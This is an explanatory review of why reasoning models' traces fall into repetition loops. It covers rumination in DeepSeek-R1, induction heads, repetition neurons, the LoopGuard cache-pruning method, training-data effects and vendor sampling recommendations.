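# Loops in the reasoning traces of language models and what activations show about them

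## Reasoning traces, loops and the tools for looking inside a model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most traces end in an answer, but some repeat the same sentence, run of digits or line of argument until the model reaches its output limit, and the user pays for the output without getting an answer. Language models repeated themselves long before they were trained to reason, and researchers have studied that older fault under the name text degeneration. It is less clear whether loops in reasoning traces are the same fault or something that reasoning training added. The text alone can hardly settle this, so researchers have begun to examine the numbers that a model computes while it loops.

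### How a model writes a trace

A language model takes all the text so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate routine picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model's own output therefore becomes input, just like the user's question. This makes loops possible, because repeated text in the input may raise the probability that the model produces the same text again.

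The routine that picks the token has a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before a random draw. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, while lowering it concentrates nearly all the probability on the most likely ones. At temperature 0, the routine always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the random choices that might get a model out of a loop, but it does not make a loop inevitable, because the text grows at every step and the model never receives exactly the same input twice.

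Developers turn a plain language model into a reasoning model largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that reached a correct answer more likely. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download its parameters. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) retraces its training. A forerunner, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for a correct answer and for the required format. As training went on, its responses grew longer and it began to revisit what it had already written, in passages called reflection that often open with "wait" or "alternatively".

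DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on two sets of example texts. The first, smaller set included output from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. The second held about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of other writing. R1 may therefore have learned to write "Wait" through reward, imitation, or both, and Marjanović and colleagues caution that curated examples may account for much of this habit.

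In distillation, developers train a smaller student model only to imitate text from a stronger teacher, so the student picks up the teacher's habit of rechecking its work as well as its algebra. DeepSeek distilled the 671-billion-parameter R1 into Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers often study the students instead of the teacher. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for instance, analyzes the 8-billion and 14-billion versions.

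### Loops, rechecking and overthinking

Going back over a step is often a good idea, so it helps to separate the cases. Suppose a question asks what twelve pens cost when a shop sells them at three for £2. An invented trace might begin:

> Twelve pens make four packs. Four packs at £2 come to £6. Wait, four times two is eight. The total is £8.

This is useful rechecking. The model returns to a step, and the answer improves. The trace might then go on:

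> Let me verify. Six pens cost £4, so twelve cost £8. By unit price, each pen costs two thirds of a pound, and twelve times that is £8.

Here the model is overthinking, which means continuing to reason after it has reached a correct answer. Both checks are new and both are valid. They just change nothing. A little later:

> But maybe the offer applies only once. The question mentions no limit. Could the shop restrict it to one pack? Nothing suggests so. Still, the special price might cover just the first three pens.

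One doubt keeps returning in different words, without progress: a semantic loop. And at last:

> But the question sets no limit. But the question sets no limit. But the question sets no limit.

This is a verbatim loop, the same string of tokens over and over.

The labels can overlap because they rest on different tests. A simple program can find a verbatim loop by comparing strings. Identifying overthinking requires the answer key, and by that test everything in the pen trace after the first "£8" is overthinking, including both loops. On a harder problem, a model may loop without ever having reached an answer, and that isn't overthinking. A semantic loop is the hardest to identify because someone has to judge whether a restated doubt is the same as the old one.

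Overthinking is common even in traces that don't loop. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance found that more than half of the correct answers from three reasoning models contained needless steps after the first correct solution. In one trace, the model reached the solution after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

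### Rumination in DeepSeek-R1

R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces outsiders could read. Marjanović and colleagues (journal version January 2026) read a great many of them and found a regular structure. R1 starts by restating the problem. It then breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer, in a stage they call the bloom cycle, which is usually the longest. After that it goes through a series of reconstruction cycles, each reconsidering something from earlier, and gives a final decision. To test this scheme, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the stages in 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, and inspected the labels by hand. The time R1 spent restating the problem hardly varied between tasks, and most of the difference in length came from the reconstruction cycles.

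In some of these cycles R1 tried a new way of breaking up the problem, but in many others it went back, sometimes several times, to one it had already examined. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination.

One of their examples is a question about a 200-gigabyte download that runs at 2 gigabytes a minute. At 40 per cent, the computer forces a restart that takes 20 minutes, and the download has to start over. R1 reached the right total of 160 minutes (40 plus 20 plus 100) in its bloom cycle. It then showed both overthinking and a semantic loop, as described above, by spending several more cycles on whether the download really started from the beginning, although the question included that fact.

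Rechecking can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When asked how many ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them must sit together, R1 first got 720, which is correct. In the next cycle it used a different method and got 240. It got 240 again in cycle 13, and by cycle 20 its answer was 480. A third trace, from a programming task with a long codebase, is closer to a verbatim loop. Whole paragraphs recur unchanged, each ending with the statement that "this is a problem", and Marjanović and colleagues describe the loop as seemingly infinite.

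The study measured rumination by the 5-gram repetition rate, which is the share of five-word sequences in a trace that are repeats, and by lexical diversity, which is how varied the vocabulary is. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems graded from level 1 to level 5, repetition rose with difficulty. Across three mathematics benchmarks, there was some evidence that wrong answers came with more repetition than right ones. The study also tested sentences that sound fine but make no meaningful comparison, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did". Questions about these sentences produced traces that were on average over 1,000 tokens longer than those for normal counterparts, with significantly more repetition. Traces for the normal sentences were often around 1,000 tokens long, with a second cluster at about 3,000.

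The repetition rate measures repeated wording, which is only a rough sign of a loop. In a verbatim loop, nearly every five-word sequence is a repeat, so the rate climbs towards 100 per cent, but the semantic loop about the pens would score close to zero. A model that copies out a formula or quotes the question scores as repetitive even though this repetition is harmless. Length can also raise the rate, because a longer text has more chances to repeat any given phrase, and harder problems get longer traces. However, when Marjanović and colleagues compared the four kinds of task, long reconstruction did not always go with a high repetition rate, so length cannot fully explain it.

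In a separate experiment, Marjanović and colleagues tested how much of its reasoning trace R1 needs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. R1 averaged 1,388 tokens of reasoning and got 96.58 per cent right. They then cut the traces off at a fixed budget and made the model answer from whatever it had. A budget of 768 tokens removed 44.7 per cent of the text and lowered accuracy by only 3.2 per cent. Because these problems are easy, the result is weak evidence about contest mathematics.

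Not every reasoning model writes like R1. In a later comparison on MATH-500, Marjanović and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 went through the same stages and used the same "Wait" as R1, with even longer traces. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss wrote much shorter traces, without the cycles of self-checking. A model can evidently be competent without ruminating, which suggests that training is one cause of rumination. But the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show which part of training is responsible.

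### Reports from users of closed models

Users report that closed models loop too, though the evidence is anecdotal. In a post on Google's developer forum headed *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user called Tommy_Asai described a fault in 3 to 5 per cent of requests when sending more than a hundred at once. On a programming exercise about flipping bits, run at temperature 0, the model tested one integer after another, opened each test with "Wait, let's check", and found each one correct. It used 15,356 tokens of reasoning and never gave the answer. Someone who replied to the post tried to reproduce the loop and could not. Another user, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, reported hundreds of lines of "Done", "Yes" and "End thought".

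The second case is close to a verbatim loop. The first is harder to classify, because the number changes each time while the sentence around it stays the same. Google has since replaced both models. The forum posts don't show how common such failures were among all requests, and they include only the text the models produced. Outsiders cannot read a closed model's activations, so most evidence about what happens inside a model during a loop comes from open-weight models.

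### Hidden states, probes and interventions

A model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it holds a list of some thousands of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, or activation. Each layer updates the hidden states from the layer below, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's state. Tokens affect one another through attention. For the current position, the model computes how much weight to give each earlier position and mixes in information from those positions accordingly. Attention lets a phrase from 2,000 tokens ago affect the next word, so it is an obvious place to look when a model repeats its own earlier text.

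The simplest tool for reading a hidden state is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train without changing the model. For example, they could train a linear probe on hidden states from traces that loop and traces that do not. The probe learns one weight for each number in the hidden state, adds up the weighted numbers, and predicts "loop" when the sum passes a threshold. The term goes back to Alain and Bengio, who used such classifiers to see what information each layer of a network makes available, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The survey also warns that a powerful enough probe may learn the task on its own instead of revealing something already laid out in the model. One safeguard, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, is to train a second probe on random labels and check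 whether it does nearly as well.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present in a model's hidden states. During a verbatim loop, the model's context contains repetitive text, so its hidden states differ from those of a model that is making progress. A probe can detect this difference without identifying what caused the loop. A probe that predicts a loop before the first repeat is more interesting, but it might be detecting that the problem is hard, and hard problems lead to loops for reasons the probe doesn't identify.

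To find out whether the information affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to change it and observe the result. In steering, they pick a direction *v* in the space of hidden states and replace each hidden state *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model is writing, where α sets the strength of the change. They can also subtract the part of *h* that lies along *v*. Interventions work well with probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning* summarises work in which Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction for a feature, removed it, and measured how far the model's performance changed.

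Interventions can also mislead. A hard enough push in almost any direction will disrupt the text, which may stop a loop even if that direction has nothing to do with looping. A good experiment therefore also tries pushes of the same size in random directions and checks that the answers stay correct. A direction that makes the model more likely to close its reasoning will cut every trace short, whether or not it loops, so stopping loops this way doesn't explain why they happen.

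Probing and steering both require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove that requirement. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Researchers then look up the passages where a feature is strongly active and give it a label, such as "repeated phrase". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with this method: some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different set. Evaluations cited in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also found that features do not reliably beat simpler methods at detecting a given property. A feature that is active during loops is no stronger evidence than a probe result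 until someone shows that increasing or decreasing its activity changes the looping.

### What starts a loop, what sustains it and what ends it

With these tools the question of a shared mechanism becomes manageable, provided one takes it in pieces.

The first repeat in a loop could come from a weakness that all language models share, or from a trained habit of reflection that continues when there is nothing left to check. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) offers a first hint, reporting that loops of digits occurred in every type of model tested, while loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. Evidence from hidden states can help identify the cause only if it comes from before the repetition begins.

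In ordinary text, each repetition makes the next one more probable, and researchers have traced part of this effect to circuits that copy earlier text. If the same circuits sustain reasoning loops, attention should show the same copying during a loop, and disabling those circuits should break both verbatim and semantic loops. Verbatim loops are more likely to depend on these circuits, because a semantic loop uses new words each time, so copying tokens can't fully explain it.

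Often only the token limit ends a loop. But a reasoning model also has a special token that closes the trace, and that token has some probability at every step. The Decoder reports that when Huang and colleagues selected lines of reasoning by their average probability over the whole chain, the closing token ranked first at the points where those lines ended. That finding concerns overthinking and may not apply to loops. A loop might persist because the closing token has become improbable, or because the token is a close second at every step and greedy decoding never picks it.

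The three answers can differ. A loop could start with a behavior learned in reasoning training and then continue because of copying mechanisms that every language model has.

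## How ordinary text loops sustain themselves inside a model

Research on text degeneration usually starts from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019). They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document. A passage counted as stuck if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times. With greedy decoding, 73.66 per cent of the passages were stuck, compared with 0.28 per cent of passages written by people.

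Random sampling prevented most of these loops. Sampling from the model's full distribution left only 0.22 per cent of passages stuck, but the text was often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues instead proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With that total set to 95 per cent, 0.36 per cent of passages got stuck. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 and allowing only the 40 most likely tokens raised the rate to 8.86 per cent.

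The model's probabilities already favored loops, and random sampling mostly kept the text out of them. GPT-2 found its own looping greedy text much more predictable than human text, with a perplexity of 1.50 compared to 12.38. A perplexity of 1.50 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had between one and two equally likely tokens to choose from.

### Each repeat makes the next more likely

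Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that the probability of a phrase rose each time the phrase was repeated, even for random phrases. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, called self-reinforcement, in *Learning to Break the Loop*. With the sentence "I love oranges," for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did the same for 3,000 sentences, a third from books, a third from Wikipedia and a third made of random tokens, repeating each sentence up to 100 times in the input of a 750-million-parameter model.

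After one earlier copy of a sentence, more than 90 per cent of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Almost every further copy raised the average probability until it levelled off near a ceiling. The share of tokens that were the model's top choice also rose. That share matters most for greedy decoding, which always picks the top choice and so cannot leave the loop once every token of the sentence is the top choice after the one before.

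When a sentence was more probable to begin with, its probability rose faster with repetition and levelled off after fewer copies. Greedy decoding picks probable tokens, so it tends to write the kind of sentence that repeats most easily.

The model probably did not learn this from examples of looping text. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained it on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which only about 0.02 per cent of sentences repeat the one before.

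Their remedy, DITTO, is a short round of extra training on artificially repeated sentences. It penalises the model unless each copy is only half as probable as the previous one. The share of duplicate sentences in greedy output fell from 14.50 to 2.85 per cent, and the model's predictions of ordinary text improved slightly. With DITTO, the probability of a repeated sentence dropped with each copy. Two older training methods also reduced repetition, but the probability still rose with each copy. A model can therefore loop less often even though each repetition still makes the next more likely. The same could be true after a fix for reasoning loops.

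### Copying by induction heads

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the climb but did not explain what computes it. The best-known candidate is a circuit that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Each layer of a model runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and the circuit consists of two heads in different layers.

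At one point in the verbatim loop from the pen example, the text reads "But the question sets no limit. But the question". A head in an earlier layer has already added some information about the previous token to each token's hidden state, so the state for "sets" includes the fact that "question" came before it. At the final "question", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the token that followed the earlier "question". That token is "sets", so the head raises the score of "sets" as the next token. Once "sets" has been appended, the same process raises the score of "no", then "limit", then the full stop, and then "But", which begins the next copy.

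Induction heads complete the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are. This fits the finding that even sentences of random tokens reinforce themselves. Induction heads explain how a loop continues much better than how it starts. Something else has to produce the second "But" after the first "limit.", because at that point there may be nothing to copy.

Models rely on these heads for useful work such as in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text, as when a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models, much of this ability disappeared. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

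Copying may also play a part in semantic loops. Olsson and colleagues found heads that also complete approximate patterns, in which the earlier passage only resembles the current one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a separate group of heads that copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. If the same holds for loops, disabling the token-level heads could turn a verbatim loop into a semantic one instead of ending it.

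Ordinary repetition may not all come from this circuit. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory from Wang and colleagues that a loop starts when induction heads dominate the output scores and suppress the contributions of other heads. But the survey also reports that *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) concludes that two distinct mechanisms sustain repetition in parallel. Only one of them is this kind of in-context copying, in which the model predicts each token with high confidence. Reasoning loops therefore have more than one baseline for comparison, and a reasoning loop without the signs of induction copying could still be an ordinary one.

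### Repetition neurons

Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token's hidden state separately. The network's individual units are called neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that respond to repetition in three English models and one Japanese model, each with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters.

Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and marked the point where the repeated passage appeared for the second time. They then measured how much each neuron's average activation changed from the 30 tokens before that point to the 30 tokens after it. Only a few neurons, called repetition neurons, changed a lot. The top ones in Google's Gemma-2B became more active as the repetition went on, much like the probabilities in the work of Xu, Liu and colleagues. Most repetition neurons were in the last layer,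 with a second cluster around the middle. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle ones detect a repeated pattern and the ones in the last layer make the model reproduce it.

A neuron picked out this way might merely respond to repeated input, so Hiraoka and Inui tested whether the repetition neurons help cause loops. On 100 new looping texts per model, they set these neurons to zero from the start of the loop. This removed the repetition in up to 25 per cent of the texts, or 35 per cent with the best settings, more than switching off randomly chosen neurons did. Hiraoka and Inui ask what causes the other 70 per cent.

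They also ran the experiment in reverse, adding 1.0 to the neurons' activations while a model wrote text that would not normally loop, and more texts looped. In one case, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the intervention began. It finished its current sentence normally, then started to reproduce sentences from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to promote copying from earlier text rather than immediate repetition of a single word. However, the control weakens this result, because boosting random neurons also produced many loops. A large enough disturbance may make a model repeat itself regardless of which neurons are changed.

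*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports a similar effect in ordinary models. Activating certain sparse autoencoder features increased repetition, but activating the same number of common features did not.

### How the heads and neurons connect

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested the two sets of components together on in-context learning tasks, mainly in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt contained ten labelled sequences, some with a pattern such as "XHXH" and some without, and the model had to label an eleventh.

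Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered the model's accuracy at labelling patterned sequences by 38 to 68 percentage points, depending on the task. Switching off the top 3 per cent of induction heads, about 31 of them, lowered it by 53 to 77 points. Switching off both groups lowered it by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks, while removing random heads and neurons had almost no effect. Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate neurons that make the model follow it.

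The numbers fit a cascade only loosely. If the neurons only passed on the heads' output, switching off the heads alone would do all the damage, and switching off the neurons as well would add nothing. The extra loss could mean that the neurons also get information by another route, or that some of the remaining 97 per cent of heads were still doing a little copying. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these roles only from what happened when they removed the heads and neurons.

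The results were less clear for 100 texts with actual loops. Switching off the late neurons cut repetition by up to 40 per cent. Removing the top induction heads also cut it sharply, but removing more heads brought some of it back, and removing random heads also reduced it somewhat.

Doan and colleagues found one way to reduce repetition with few side effects, which was to switch off repetition neurons in the middle layers. This barely affected pattern recognition and lowered translation scores by less than one point on the 100-point BLEU scale. Switching off the late repetition neurons lowered them by 4 to 12 points. These side effects matter because a reasoning model has to copy numbers and intermediate results from one step to the next, so a crude intervention that disrupts copying might stop loops but also cause algebra errors.

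### LoopGuard and the locked tail

In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more mathematical account of why a loop is stable once it exists. For every token, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The head multiplies the current token's query with each earlier token's key to get a score. The scores set the attention weights, and the head uses these weights to mix the values. Keys and values of past tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the KV cache.

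Most current models also use rotary position encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query at position *t* meets a key at position *i*, the two rotations partly cancel, and the score is

> s(t, i) = Σⱼ qⱼ(t)ᵀ R(ωⱼ(t − i)) kⱼ(i)

where *j* numbers the pairs, R is a rotation and ωⱼ is the speed at which pair *j* rotates. The positions enter only through the distance *t* − *i*.

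Now suppose that the text has settled into a loop *P* tokens long. The query at position *t* is then nearly the same as the one a full cycle earlier, and so are the keys:

> q(t) ≈ q(t − P) and k(i) ≈ k(i − P), so s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P)

The repeated sentence "But the question sets no limit." is about seven tokens long. The attention score between positions 207 and 201 nearly equals the score between positions 200 and 194, because both pairs are six apart and hold the same words. Xu, Wu and colleagues also bound the difference between such scores. If queries change by at most δq and keys by at most δk from one cycle to the next, each pair adds at most |k|δq + |q|δk + δqδk to the change in the score.

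If the scores hardly change and attention concentrates on the repeated tail of the text, each head produces nearly the same output as in the previous cycle. The model then computes nearly the same hidden states and predicts the same tokens. These add another copy to the tail, which continues the loop.

This derivation explains why a loop persists but not how it starts, since it assumes that the queries and keys are already periodic. Xu, Wu and colleagues also argue that small disturbances die out, so the text returns to its loop. That holds only if the model's updates shrink such disturbances, a condition they state but do not measure.

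The evidence that heads lock onto the tail includes attention maps from selected heads, which show narrow vertical stripes. A vertical stripe means many successive tokens attend to the same earlier position. An induction head should produce a diagonal line instead, because its target moves forward by one position with each new token. The maps are good evidence that attention narrows during a loop, but they don't show that induction heads are responsible.

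Xu, Wu and colleagues also say that reusing the cache stabilises the loop, but the cache can only make a difference when the software discards part of it to save memory. A complete cache holds the same keys and values that the model would get by computing them again, so storing them can't by itself make a loop more stable. H2O, one of the methods that discard part of the cache, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, and during a loop those are likely to be the repeated ones.

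#### Detecting a loop and cutting it out

The LoopGuard tool checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: fewer than 20 per cent of the tokens are distinct, a standard compression program can shrink the text to less than 12 per cent of its size, and more than about six tokens in a row each had a probability above 90 per cent. It flags a loop only if at least two signs are present and the text has also stopped introducing new material or is visibly repeating its own ending. This last condition keeps brief, harmless repeats from being flagged.

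LoopGuard then deletes most of the cache. It keeps at most 1,024 tokens: the first 32, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some recent tokens from outside the repeated blocks. The model continues writing from what is left. If it soon starts looping again, LoopGuard keeps even less of the recent text.

The test set, LoopBench (unrelated to the reasoning-loop benchmark of the same name), consists of 500 prompts built to cause loops. In 300 of them, the model must extract names from long, repetitive news transcripts into JSON, a strict data format. In the other 200, it must interpret a story, correct itself, expand the interpretation and repeat. All runs used greedy decoding and had a limit of 2,500 tokens. A run counted as a loop if its output had low variety, compressed well and came within 20 tokens of that limit. The table gives the percentage of runs that looped. StreamingLLM,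 another memory-saving method, keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones.

| Prompts and model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name extraction, Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.3 |
| Name extraction, Llama3.2-1B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Repeated interpretation, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 2.7 |
| Repeated interpretation, Llama3.2-1B | 94.7 | 98.4 | 100 | 2.3 |

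The drop is large, and it shows that a loop usually ends when attention can no longer reach the repeated text. With a cruder version of LoopGuard that pruned the cache constantly, without waiting for a loop, 79.8 per cent of runs still looped, so shortening the context is evidently not enough on its own.

Some of the drop comes from the scoring. LoopGuard's detector uses the same measures of variety and compression as the definition of a loop, with the same thresholds, so it intervenes on exactly what the test counts. It intervened 4.8 times per run on average, which suggests that many loops returned after the first intervention. Xu, Wu and colleagues concede that it may miss repetition in varied wording, so it can't catch most semantic loops.

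H2O and StreamingLLM both do worse than the full cache on the interpretation prompts. The theory predicts this for H2O, but StreamingLLM discards tokens without using attention scores. Only the small difference between the two methods can therefore support the idea that attention-based selection contributes to the loop.

These results are a limited guide to reasoning loops. The interpretation prompts tell the model to go round in circles, so some of those loops come partly from following instructions. Llama3.2-1B is an ordinary language model, not one trained to reason. Qwen3-1.7B comes from a family trained to reason, but Xu, Wu and colleagues do not report whether its reasoning mode was on, and the sample outputs begin directly with JSON and contain no reasoning trace.

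### Does repetition come from the data or the network?

Another view is that models repeat themselves because their training text does, and that the mechanisms inside the trained model are secondary. The main evidence for this view comes from *Repetition In Repetition Out* by Li, Lan and colleagues (2023). They sorted the documents in five datasets by a two-word version of the 5-gram repetition rate, divided each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

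Their second experiment comes closer to testing cause. While training GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, they randomly blocked its attention to words that occurred more than once in a passage. Repetition in greedy output fell from 47.05 to 9.78 per cent, not far from the 3.56 per cent in human text. Blocking attention to the same number of random words reduced it only to 38.33 per cent. Blocking repeated words also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26.

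Li and colleagues see self-reinforcement as a by-product of the same learning. In ordinary writing, a word tied to the topic becomes more probable after it first appears. A model correctly learns this pattern but then overapplies it to its own output. This would also answer the puzzle raised by Xu, Liu and colleagues, since a model could learn to repeat itself from repeated words without ever seeing repeated sentences.

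The blocking experiment is less purely a test of the training data than its interpretation implies. It left the training text unchanged but prevented the network from attending to earlier copies of a word while it learned. Induction heads need that ability, so the same result would be expected if copying circuits cause the repetition.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, took a different approach to the dispute by comparing 17 existing models from various groups. The test starts a model with two random tokens, adds its most probable next token, drops the oldest token, and repeats, so the model only ever receives the last two tokens. It uses 96 random starts per model and measures the share that end in a single token repeating forever, such as an endless run of line breaks. Vera Zúñiga calls a model a funnel if this share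 is at least 30 per cent and at least 30 per cent of starts end on the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

The most useful comparison is among models trained on the same text, a public collection called The Pile. Pythia, with 160 million parameters, got stuck from 43 per cent of starts. GPT-Neo, with 125 million, got stuck from 5 per cent, and two non-transformer models of similar size never got stuck. The difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo persisted in much larger versions. The larger GPT-Neo models reached the line break about as often as the Pythia models did, but they did not stay there.

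Models of similar size trained on the same text can therefore differ in whether they get stuck in this way. The census doesn't show why, because the families also differ in their tokenisers and training schedules, among other things. Nor does it refute Li and colleagues, who changed how models were trained and observed the effect, whereas Vera Zúñiga only observed finished models. One comparison did vary the data, using a version of Pythia trained on The Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. That version was still a funnel, at 43 per cent against 46 for the standard one. But the smaller collection ran out before training ended, so the model was trained on much of the text twice, which undermines the comparison.

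The two-token window is a bigger restriction. In companion work, Vera Zúñiga found that when models received 16 tokens instead of two, the share of stuck starts dropped to zero in four of six models. Two tokens cannot contain a repeated sentence, so the census is not evidence about the rise that Xu, Liu and colleagues measured, or about loops as long as those in reasoning traces.

The two views are compatible. Vera Zúñiga cites Aoyama and Wilcox's finding that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training text determines whether induction heads form. Training on repetitive text would then give a network copying circuits, and those circuits would sustain the loop.

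The data view also applies to later training. Without any fine-tuning, 47.79 per cent of the two-word sequences written by Meta's Llama2-7B were repeats. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on instructions and answers with little repetition, the figure fell to 15.08 per cent. Fine-tuning it instead on more repetitive Wikipedia text raised the figure to 54.10 per cent. Reasoning traces restate formulas, recheck results and return to earlier steps, so on the data view, a student model distilled from them may learn to loop more readily even if its copying circuits are no different from other models'. Li and colleagues did not train on reasoning traces, so their experiments do not test this prediction.

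## Sampling settings that vendors recommend against loops

Companies that release open-weight reasoning models tell users which sampling settings make loops less likely in the model card, the documentation page that comes with the weights. In the card for R1, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". It set the lower limit to prevent loops and the upper limit to prevent incoherence.

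DeepSeek also lists endless repetition among R1-Zero's problems, in a passage copied in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1*. R1-Zero had no example traces to imitate, so a reasoning model can evidently loop without them, though imitating a teacher's repetitive traces may make a student model loop more.

*QwQ-32B*, the card for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025, recommends much the same settings. To "avoid endless repetitions", Qwen advises using a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling (top-p) at 95 per cent instead of greedy decoding. If loops persist, users can add a presence penalty of up to 2, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. Qwen warns that a high penalty may occasionally make the model mix languages and slightly lower its performance. Qwen seems to have added the advice on the penalty later, since an earlier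 version of the card includes the advice on temperature but not on the penalty.

For the Qwen3 family, which followed in April 2025, Qwen again uses a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 in its example commands. Many recent Qwen models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and Qwen calls the first option thinking mode. For general tasks in thinking mode, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for the later Qwen3.5-9B. For an 8-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, it keeps the temperature at 1.0 but turns the presence penalty off by setting it to 0.

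The two models differ in size as well as generation, so Qwen has not necessarily fixed the loops. A 9-billion-parameter model may simply need more help than one three times as large. Qwen also still recommended a presence penalty for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode in its card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another model of the same generation. The card gave the penalty as 1.5 in one place and 2.0 in another until a user pointed out the difference, so the exact value is probably not critical. If loops were mainly a product of long reasoning traces, one might expect Qwen to recommend the penalty in thinking mode instead. But Qwen may have left it out of thinking mode because it does little good in a long trace, for reasons that the formulas below make clear.

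Qwen3.6 is no longer the latest generation. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in December 2026 (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

### Temperature and top-p

At each step, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *zᵢ*. The sampling software turns the scores into probabilities with the temperature *T*:

> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

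The odds between two tokens *a* and *b* therefore depend only on the difference between their scores:

> pₐ / p_b = exp((zₐ − z_b) / T)

Suppose a model is in a verbatim loop, where the token that continues the loop has a logit of 8 and another token that would leave it has a logit of 5. At a temperature of 1, the odds of continuing rather than leaving are e³, or about 20 to 1. At 0.6, they are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. As the temperature approaches 0, the odds grow without limit and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

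A temperature of 0.6 favours the looping token more strongly than the model's own probabilities do. It helps only in comparison with greedy decoding, because it leaves some chance of escaping the loop at every token. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Word Salad Chopper* that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of repetitive chunks in one distilled model's MATH-500 traces from 45.4 to 10.9 per cent.

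Top-p can remove the chance of escape. If the two tokens in the example are the only serious candidates, the looping token has a probability of 95.3 per cent at a temperature of 1. That exceeds the recommended top-p threshold of 95 per cent, so the software discards the other token and always picks the looping one. At a temperature of 0.6, the looping token is even more probable. The recommended settings therefore amount to greedy decoding whenever one token's probability reaches the threshold. Self-reinforcement makes this more likely as a loop goes on.

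This may be one reason loops still occur at the recommended settings. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemma 4 models at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. The smallest of the four models still looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations, though it wasn't writing a reasoning trace.

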